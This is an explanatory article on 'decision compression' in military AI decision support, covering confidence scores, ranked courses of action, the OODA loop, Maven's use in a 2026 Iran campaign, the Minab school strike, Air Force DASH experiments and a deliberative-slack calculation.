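# Decision compression in crises: AI confidence scores, ranked options and the risk of hasty military responses

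## What is decision compression?

Decision compression is the shortening of the time between first learning of an event and deciding to act on it, especially the time people spend weighing the choice. The term is used in a dispute about military software that sorts intelligence, scores how likely each finding is to be right, and ranks possible responses. Critics think this software reduces deliberation and makes a hasty use of force more likely. Defenders think it takes over slow clerical work, giving commanders more time and better options.

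In a hypothetical case, a warship is patrolling a strait during a week of high tension between two states. Its radar picks up an aircraft that does not answer radio calls and whose course is consistent with either an attack or a lost civilian pilot. The screen in the operations room labels the aircraft "hostile, 78%" and lists three responses in ranked order: fire an interceptor missile; lock on with the fire-control radar and broadcast a warning; or turn away and keep watching. The captain has four minutes to choose before the aircraft is close enough to launch a missile of its own.

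### The terms

The software on the ship is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and offers findings or recommendations that a person accepts or rejects. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, such systems assist people at different levels of the chain of command, with tasks from logistics and recruitment to intelligence and targeting. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which takes the military as its case study, objects that most critiques are about "AI" in general, although each type of system has its own limits and uses. A finding about a program that spots tanks in satellite images may be useless for assessing one that drafts battle plans.

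Each response on the captain's list is a course of action, the military term for a plan offered to a commander as one option among several. Staff officers have traditionally drafted these by hand. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several at once. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports on US Army research into software that would let commanders explore courses of action by simulation during a live operation. Ranked options are courses of action that a system has already put in order of preference.

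The 78% is a confidence score, a system's estimate of how likely one of its outputs is to be right. Such displays are plausible. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut studying enemy markers that carry threat levels and confidence scores. It is easy to read too much into the captain's 78%. It applies to the label "hostile" and not to the advice to fire, which also depends on the consequences of a mistake. It can be read as a 78% chance only if the system has good calibration, meaning that about 78 of every 100 tracks with that score turn out to be hostile. It also leaves out analytic confidence, the soundness of the basis for the estimate, so three good sensors in agreement and one smeared radar return could both yield 78%.

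Deliberation is the human work of questioning evidence, comparing options and considering consequences before deciding. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that benchmarks language models as military advisers, sets a demanding standard for deliberation, under which the operator must be able to assess and compare the machine's courses of action critically, with enough time and some awareness of the system's limitations. That time comes from the decision window, which runs from the first sign of an event to the last moment at which a response can still work. Deliberative slack is the time left in that window after sensing, analysis, briefing and execution. If those stages take three of the captain's four minutes, the slack is one minute.

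People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a captain fires because of a 78% confidence score without examining it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* warns that heavy mental load, time pressure and high stakes all amplify this bias. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that is accurate enough to follow, as when a captain dismisses a well-calibrated warning because a computer produced it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two at the United States Military Academy and among the general public.

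The last term is escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes the political scientist Michael Brecher's definition, which covers three kinds of change: from an incipient to a full-scale crisis, from nonviolence to violence, and from little or no violence to severe violence. Much of the worry about compression concerns inadvertent escalation, in which people intensify a conflict without intending or foreseeing it. For example, the captain who shoots down a lost pilot to protect the ship could start a war without meaning to.

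### Where the phrase comes from

The United States and Israel opened their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. After a month the total was 13,000. On 3 March The Guardian published *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026). The same day Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, reported the view of Craig Jones, a lecturer in war and conflict at Newcastle University, that AI had compressed the "kill chain", the sequence from identifying a target to destroying it. The phrase "decision compression" (*kompresja decyzji*) appeared in the Polish press that month, when CHIP's *Najbardziej niepokojąca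 zmiana wojny nie ma silnika ani skrzydeł* (2026) described decisions being compressed into a window so narrow that real deliberation becomes a luxury. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* used the English phrase to paraphrase Jones.

The phrase was in use before the war made it familiar. C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence is critical to accelerated decision making* (2022), an opinion piece by the technology chief of the firm Empower AI, praised the Pentagon for recognising "the potential of AI in decision compression". Its example is an operations centre looking for air support, where an operator spends several minutes searching for available aircraft, their call signs and their munitions. Nobody would object to saving that time. In 2026, CHIP used the phrase for a danger, the loss of time in which analysts argue, lawyers ask questions and commanders have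 doubts. Much of the disagreement over decision compression is about which kind of time the software removes.

Militaries wanted to save time long before either usage appeared. In the Second World War, it could take weeks or months to go from photographing a target to assembling a complete file on it, according to Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. The US military then spent decades trying to shorten this process, which it called "compressing the kill chain". It had a strong reason to do so in 1991, when Iraq's mobile Scud launchers fired and drove off before anyone could hit them. After 2001, the armed Predator drone addressed this problem by carrying both the camera and the missile. Jones and Kinsella describe AI as the latest step in this effort. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying of the Iran campaign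 that AI tools can reduce work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

### Boyd's loop

The theory behind the push for faster military decisions comes largely from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor. Boyd presented his ideas in slide briefings, which Air University Press collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2017). He began with dogfights, for which aircraft designers had long concentrated on gaining energy by flying higher and faster. Boyd wanted an aircraft that could both lose and gain energy more quickly than its opponent while outturning it, and he called such rapid switches "fast transients". *Fast transients?* (Slightly East of New, 2010) relates that he then extended the idea from air combat to all conflict, arguing that winning requires operating at a faster tempo than the adversary.

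In Boyd's account, an adversary repeatedly observes events, orients himself (works out what they mean), decides and acts. This cycle is called the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps. A side that moves quickly enough gets "inside" the other's loop, so that the slower side's picture of the situation is out of date by the time it acts, which leads to confusion and disorder. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) sums up the method as repeatedly changing the situation faster than the other side can figure you out.

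Popular versions of Boyd's OODA loop kept the emphasis on speed and dropped much of the rest. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) says people over-simplify Boyd's ideas into the rule that the shorter loop always wins, and Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* calls the four-step loop shorthand for a richer model. The difference matters for AI. In reply to an essay by White (2026), of the US Army War College, on how AI affects the loop, one reader argued that a machine-made picture of the battlefield improves only observation. On this view, orientation, which means revising one's own understanding of the situation, gets no faster and may drop out.

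American doctrine nevertheless gives speed a high priority. Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) defines "decision dominance" as the ability to understand, decide and act faster than the enemy. It quotes the 2023 AI adoption strategy, in which the Pentagon promised to make commanders' decisions both faster and better. Jones and Kinsella quote another passage of AI strategy, in which the Pentagon states more bluntly that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

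Boyd's logic fits a crisis poorly. Confusing the enemy helps in a war, but in a crisis that both sides want to survive, an opponent who cannot tell what is happening may assume the worst. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the nuclear version of this problem, in which autonomous systems could compress decision cycles in conventional war and the fear of losing quickly could push leaders towards rapid escalation.

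### The claim as a chain

The critics' case has four steps, each of which leans on the one before.

1. Software speeds up the analysis of incoming information.
2. People spend less time deliberating.
3. Confidence scores and ranked options make it easier to accept what the machine proposes.
4. Choices made this way raise the risk of escalation.

Few critics set out every step of the argument. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers the middle steps, stating that automation bias, compressed decision windows and the mismatch between machine and human speed turn nominal supervision into "rubber-stamping". The paper presents this as something that happens systematically, but it is better treated as a hypothesis, because any step can fail while the others hold.

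Faster analysis is the least disputed, but the gain can be smaller than advertised. Even the enthusiastic 2022 C4ISRNET piece acknowledged that separate networks and poor access to data were holding the Pentagon back. Faster analysis also doesn't correct outdated data. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people by one count and 175 by another. Many observers suspected AI targeting, but CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that subsequent reporting pointed to outdated intelligence rather than AI itself. The strike is therefore weak evidence for the chain, though pressure to produce targets quickly may help explain why nobody caught the error.

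Deliberation need not shrink when analysis speeds up. Breaking Defense (2020) gave the defenders' argument that AI automates a staff's "grunt work", the hours or days spent cross-referencing reports and preparing a briefing, and lets the commander see the situation unfold in real time. The time saved can go into deliberation or into an earlier strike, depending on how the rest of the decision window is used. A high rate of decisions does not necessarily mean that each one is rushed. Vision of Humanity reports an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, but a hundred officers working in parallel would have six minutes for each decision.

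Users do not always readily accept a machine's recommendations, either because they distrust the machine or because they go on thinking for themselves. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a US Army test of critics' fear that planning software would make officers plan by the book. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth did the same brigade planning tasks, one by hand and the other with decision aids. The observers found no evidence of formulaic planning. The result counts against the critics' fear, but an exercise with sixteen officers cannot rule the effect out, and the tools were much older than today's.

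Whether haste leads to escalation depends largely on which recommendation the hasty person accepts. If the top line on the captain's screen had read "turn away and keep watching", automation bias would have favoured restraint. Better information can also calm people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* acknowledges that autonomous systems might give leaders more time by replacing uncertainty, and fear of the worst, with a near real-time view of the adversary's forces.

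The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 75% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 32% chance. That figure understates the danger in one respect, because individual steps can also do harm on their own. For example, a commander who has plenty of time, and so faces no decision compression, can still approve a bad recommendation because it came with a 95% confidence score.

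### Missile defence, targeting and the choice of war

Writers on military AI often move between situations that differ in who sets the pace and in the consequences of a mistake. In missile defence, the incoming weapon sets the pace, and defenders may have seconds to respond. MITRE's *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (2021) expects hypersonic weapons to leave commanders even less time. White describes the Aegis system on warships, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as predicting where a threat will be and firing automatically. In this arrangement, which he calls "predict-act", the system acts once a prediction crosses a preset confidence threshold, and people only set the conditions beforehand. This is not decision support, because nobody accepts or rejects a recommendation in the moment. AI has also removed little deliberation in these cases, because there was never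 time for much.

Targeting within a war is different because the attacker usually has some choice about the tempo. Amoroso and Mauri call this kind of speed "induced" and give the alleged Israeli use of decision-support systems in Gaza as their example. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander to meet when the loop lasts under 90 seconds and AI has written the recommendation. The typical harm is a strike on the wrong people, which is grave but may or may not widen a war that is already under way.

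Decision compression matters most for escalation when a leader is choosing whether to start or widen a war, but the Iran figures provide little evidence about that choice. The figure of a thousand targets in 24 hours shows how fast the two militaries could strike once President Trump had given the order. It doesn't show how long he weighed the order or what software, if any, informed it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many potential targets as possible but do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. James Johnson argues in *Defence Studies* that AI cannot reliably help people understand the strategic environment at all, which makes human involvement more important as the technology spreads.

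White combines the settings in a scenario he calls a "flash war". A sensor glitch causes one side's system to make a confident but wrong prediction during a nuclear crisis. An automatic pre-emptive action follows, and the rival's automated system responds before any leader knows that a crisis has begun. White bases the scenario on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The scenario requires both sides to have predict-act systems with authority to strike first. A system that only advises a president lacks that authority, so the analogy supports a warning about automation more than one about confidence scores and ranked options. He wants commanders to demand near-certainty from the machine in a murky crisis short of war, but to accept a lower score in fast defensive fighting.

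The captain in the strait falls between these cases, with minutes to decide, as in air defence, but with consequences closer to those of a head of government's decision. Evidence from those cases therefore does not apply directly to the captain. A good record of intercepting rockets is a poor guide to how the captain will treat the 78%. The captain's choice is so hard because the war has not started yet, and a study of analysts who approve targets during a war leaves that out.

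## What do current military systems show a commander?

Maven, the Palantir platform that American forces used in Iran, is the closest well-documented counterpart to the captain's hypothetical screen in the strait. It gives a commander a single map of the battlefield, lists of possible targets and plans for striking them. Pentagon officials have described these functions openly, but they have disclosed far less about what information the software discards or how long anyone looks at a target before approving it.

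### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a truck carrying a radar parks beside a warehouse during an air campaign. Much of what the public knows about how Maven would probably handle the truck comes from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises the talk. It is a decent source for what the software does, but Stanley was a customer speaking at the vendor's own event, so it is a poor source for how well the software works.

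The truck first reaches Maven as sensor data. Stanley said the system merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture", so commanders consult one display instead of "eight or nine systems". The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports more than 150 data inputs. Presumably the commander no longer sees where two feeds disagreed, unless the designers kept such disagreements visible.

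Software then has to recognise the truck. Project Maven began in 2017 with computer vision that searched drone footage for militant hideouts. Most raw imagery still drops out of human view at the detection stage, because people tend to look where the software has found something. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, such as the truck. A fixed site, such as a barracks, usually comes from a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it.

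The confidence score is the least documented step. Detection software normally computes a score for each object and discards any that fall below a threshold. If Maven works this way, a truck that scores just under the threshold is left off the map rather than marked as doubtful. This is an inference from how such software generally works. Klare and Albergotti both describe Maven's functions in some detail, but neither mentions a confidence score on the screen.

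Accounts conflict on how a detected object, such as a truck, becomes a target. Klare writes that commanders can have the system generate target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, but he gives no source for this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The distinction matters because an analyst has to make a case for striking a point of interest, whereas an item on a target list goes forward unless somebody objects.

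Maven next proposes how to strike. According to Stanley, it finds the friendly unit best placed to hit the target and generates courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions. Albergotti adds that it helps personnel prioritize ways of hitting the target, down to the fuel required. All the options Stanley describes are attacks. The captain in the strait could also turn away and keep watching, but it is unclear whether Maven ever offers that option. It is also unclear whether a commander who sees one plan ranked above another can tell why, for example because it burns less fuel.

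The last step is human approval. Stanley said that a commander can identify a target and select a strike package by clicking on a screen, all in one system. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Admiral Cooper has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The information the approver sees at that moment remains undocumented. It would help to know whether the display gives the age of each image and how often approvers reject what it shows.

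### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested the later steps, in which software matches weapons to targets and drafts plans, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint, companies and an Air Force team write software for one task, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try it. Three sprints took place in 2025.

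The task in the second sprint, in July, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Doing this by hand is slow because a strike may also need a second aircraft, an intelligence plane and a data link. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that when an order arrived, the software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons in the area, often with reasons for the ranking. One sergeant said he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane when a space sensor might do the job without endangering a crew. For him, the point of such software was to find options he would otherwise have missed.

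Ranking matters because the software can produce more options than a person has time to read. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem. Reading one vendor's full output within the hour would leave about 0.6 seconds for each solution, so in practice people see the top of the list. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software ordered its recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation.

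Officials gave several versions of the results. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, gave his figures to reporters at a conference, and The War Zone reported them in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Air Force's own account of the third sprint, in which the software drafted whole courses of action, comes from Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

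| Sprint and source | People alone | Software | Quality of the software's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, U.S. Department of War | No time given | Under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options | On par with people |
| Second, Ohlund in DefenseScoop | No time given | 16 times faster, with 30 times as many options | Error rates similar to people's |
| Second, Claude in The War Zone | 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Not all viable |
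| Third, Henley | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

The figures for the second sprint are inconsistent. Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster, not 16, and going from three plans to ten is about a threefold increase, not thirtyfold. The two officers may have been describing different runs or tools. The software was much faster in every account, but none of the multiples is very reliable.

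Similar error rates can still mean many bad plans. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, although Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the figure above 90%. In an example Claude gave, the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can blind the weapon's sensor. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. A plan with the wrong sensor looks much like a good one, unlike a plan to send tanks on an air mission.

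### Who judged the 97%

Henley reports that in the third sprint, in September 2025, people took around 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best machine. Henley does not say who scored the plans, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force did. The Air Force also ran the experiment and has an interest in buying such tools. That does not make the scores wrong, but neither account reports whether the evaluators could tell which plans came from software.

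Everyone received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's general guidance to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company whose winning software scored 97% "had normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages into a form its program could use. The score therefore reflects people's preparation of the inputs as well as the software. Henley gives no viability figure for the other tools.

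The human crews were at a disadvantage. Most had trained for Air Force operations in the air, but the organisers deliberately included ships, space and electronic warfare in the problems, which the crews had an hour to solve. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data, because certifying new software for the real ones can take months. Under pressure, they forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best programs retained all of it.

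The 48% is easier to defend than the 97%, because a real crisis would also push people outside their training, and a commander needs a tool that stays reliable under those conditions. The 97% is harder to apply to a real crisis, when nobody will have cleaned the data first. The simulation in the third sprint also could not fully include weather, which had caused the error that Claude described in the second, and organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software had learned to avoid mistakes like the infrared weapon under cloud.

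Ohlund acknowledged that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that people still had to finish. The Air Force ran another sprint in 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no new figures for speed or viability.

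The experiments show how the Air Force expects the screen to change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps to build the decision, from a human on the loop, who receives recommendations that the computer has already triaged, prioritised and sequenced, and then will "just make some final decisions". An officer may press the same button in both arrangements, but an officer on the loop has seen much less of the material behind the choice.

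### Smaller staffs and the Agent Network

Staff officers did most of this filtering before AI, and software now lets far fewer of them do it. Jones and Kinsella cite a 2024 Georgetown University investigation of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to help process intelligence, and describe the effect as cutting a team of 2,000 to 20. The larger number usually refers to the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, the figure compares two operations about two decades apart rather than a cut at a single headquarters. It measures labour saved per target, not whether the 20 people catch as many mistakes as the 2,000 did.

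The Pentagon launched its Agent Network in June 2026. According to a War on the Rocks commentary on redesigning headquarters, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets. The description is not a test result, and it does not cover what evidence accompanies each option. If the commander receives only the options, the software has already made most of the choices about what is relevant.

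The same commentary makes a good case for some filtering. The Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs show them raw data instead of analysis. A commander who had to look at all 150 of Maven's inputs would be worse off than one with a clear map. The commentary recommends cutting the posts that produce information but keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it, since reviewing a polished recommendation is a different task from building one. That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because officers have traditionally learned to challenge plans by spending years drafting them.

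### Maven in the Iran war

The campaign's 13,000 targets averaged about 340 a day over its first 38 days. Klare gives the White House's breakdown, which includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. He also writes that Maven can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes, so the results of one round of bombing feed directly into the next.

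Some of the time saving came before the strikes began. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours proposing targets and checking whether each one fitted the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Pentagon's review of the war's opening strikes said Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. Unlike DASH, this testimony concerns real operations, but it is anonymous and second-hand.

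Maven's software has also changed since February. The Pentagon barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and according to Klare it recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. Evidence from February may therefore not apply to the version commanders use today.

### The Minab school strike

The Pentagon has published no finding on what part, if any, AI played in the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's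 *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that by October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

Public information about the error comes from two rounds of leaks. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which looked like human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, likewise blamed the people who compile target lists from satellite photos and other intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and analysts had missed that its use had changed. If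 this account is right, AI might have prevented the strike, because a program comparing old and new images could have detected the new walls and separate entrance. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack and could have asked for such a comparison, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

The September leaks, which also came out through Bloomberg, described a larger role for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Both statements can be true. Nobody was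 checking the age of the data if the staff thought Maven did so and Palantir had never agreed to provide that check.

An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. The analyst's note bore on analytic confidence, in the sense used for the captain's screen, but it never reached the record that planners used. A confidence score would have been little help if the software had computed it from the same outdated record.

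Other causes had nothing to do with software. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams whose job is to limit civilian harm. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News. The leaks do not show how much each factor contributed, or whether the strike would have gone ahead without Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. This is compatible with Albergotti's account if Maven took the compound from the old target list, but that is a guess. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided independently to attack the school.

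The September leaks suggest that people passed outdated intelligence partly because they trusted the software to catch it. CIGI, working from earlier reporting, had identified outdated intelligence rather than AI as the cause. If the unpublished report confirms the leaks, Minab would be a case of automation bias under time pressure, though an unusual one, because staff would have relied on a warning the system was never built to give. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies.

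Even a full investigation may not settle how much AI contributed to other strikes if nobody recorded what the commander saw. After an American airstrike killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, a senior official acknowledged that the strikes had used AI targeting. Jones and Kinsella report that the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

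### Lavender and Gospel

The sharpest dispute about how long people spend approving targets concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If that is right, the officer saw a name and a recommendation but had no time to examine the reasons for the recommendation.

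The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about what appears on the screen and how long people look at it. Twenty seconds would be plenty of time to look up someone whom analysts had already investigated, but far too little to decide whether that person is a combatant.

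Later commentary has not resolved the matter. In 2026, Jones and Kinsella still relied on Israeli intelligence sources for their claim that the military programmed the two systems to accept up to 100 civilian casualties, and occasionally more, for a strike on one suspected Hamas fighter. If so, the military made an important judgement before the officer's review began, because a strike within the limit would already count as permissible when it appeared on the screen. The officers' testimony deserves weight, since they described their own work and had little to gain by it, but it does not show how common the practice was. Logs of when each officer opened and approved a target would show this.

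## Does faster analysis leave more or less time to deliberate?

Software such as Maven saves staff time. Its defenders expect commanders to spend the saved time thinking. Critics expect the organisation to run a faster decision cycle, make more decisions or employ fewer staff instead.

### The slack calculation

Deliberative slack can be worked out by subtraction:

slack = decision window − (sensing + analysis + briefing + execution)

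In a hypothetical case, a mobile missile launcher will be out of reach in 60 minutes, and a headquarters must decide whether to strike it. Sensors need 10 minutes to find and confirm the launcher, the staff needs 30 to analyse the reports and brief the commander, and the strike takes 10. That leaves the commander 10 minutes to think. If software cuts analysis and briefing to 2 minutes, the commander has 38. But if the command then requires every such case to be finished within 25 minutes, from search to strike, the commander has 3 minutes to think, which is less than before the software was introduced.

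| Minutes | Window or cycle | Sensing | Analysis and briefing | Execution | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| With the software | 60 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 38 |
| With the software and a 25-minute cycle | 25 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

The software saved 28 minutes of analysis, but the decision cycle was shortened by 35, so the commander has 7 fewer minutes to deliberate than before. The commander would break even with a 32-minute cycle and gain time only with a longer one.

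The commander can also lose the time saved even if the window stays the same. If the faster staff brings four launchers to the same commander at once, the 38 minutes allow nine and a half for each, slightly less than before. If the command instead cuts analysts until analysis takes 30 minutes again, the slack returns to 10 minutes, but fewer people are there to raise an objection.

Whether faster analysis leaves more time to deliberate depends largely on who controls the deadline. The captain in the strait doesn't control it, because the aircraft is already approaching. If software cut the preparatory work from three minutes to one, the captain would have three minutes to think instead of one, and no superior would gain much by ordering a quicker answer. The defenders' prediction is strongest in cases like this and weakest in a bombing campaign, where the attacker chooses the tempo and can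 always choose a faster one.

Slack in the formula is the most time a commander could spend deliberating, and some of it may go to phone calls or waiting for a superior. The formula also counts none of the analysis time as deliberation. An analyst probably spent some of the 28 minutes saved on clerical work, but may have spent some wondering whether the launcher was a decoy. Giving the commander 28 more minutes doesn't fully replace that, because the commander may not know enough about launchers to ask the question.

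### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known figure in this debate, the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, comes from research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) based *Building the Tech Coalition* on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. She writes that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, and she counts both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET describing the goal differently, as helping "a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour".

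The two wordings imply very different amounts of time. One person making 1,000 decisions an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people share them equally and work in parallel, each decision gets 72 seconds. The Corps' targeting cell has roughly 20 people, so 72 seconds is a reasonable reading of the goal unless one commander has to approve everything. That commander would have 3.6 seconds per decision however many people worked on the earlier stages.

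Even when the number of people is known, throughput does not measure deliberation, because decisions differ in difficulty. If 20 people handle 1,000 cases in an hour, they have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time per case. If they dismiss 900 obvious non-targets at 20 seconds each, they have nine minutes for each of the other 100. But if an analyst, a lawyer and an officer must each review every case, each reviewer has an average of 24 seconds per case. An hourly total also leaves out earlier work, such as a legal review of a fixed site months before.

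It is doubtful that the US military has reached the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity suggests that it has, citing Admiral Cooper's remark that AI turns hours or days of work into seconds, but Cooper was describing how long a process takes, not how many decisions people make in an hour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave more useful evidence in a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose. He stated that the military used AI in Iran to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, which is about 21 targets an hour. The number of decisions could be higher, because this figure leaves out every target that people rejected, but 21 is still far below 1,000. It is also impossible to tell from the figure how long anyone spent on a target without knowing how many people shared the work.

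### What absorbs the saved time

There is some evidence that the American military has already used part of the saving from faster analysis to work with fewer people or strike more targets. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps mostly saved labour. According to Probasco, its cell of about 20 people showed it could match the targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison is between exercises and a real war, and it shows fewer people, not necessarily a faster process. In Iran, the military seems to have used the saving to strike more targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If the same number of people had worked the same hours, each target would have received a tenth as much attention as before.

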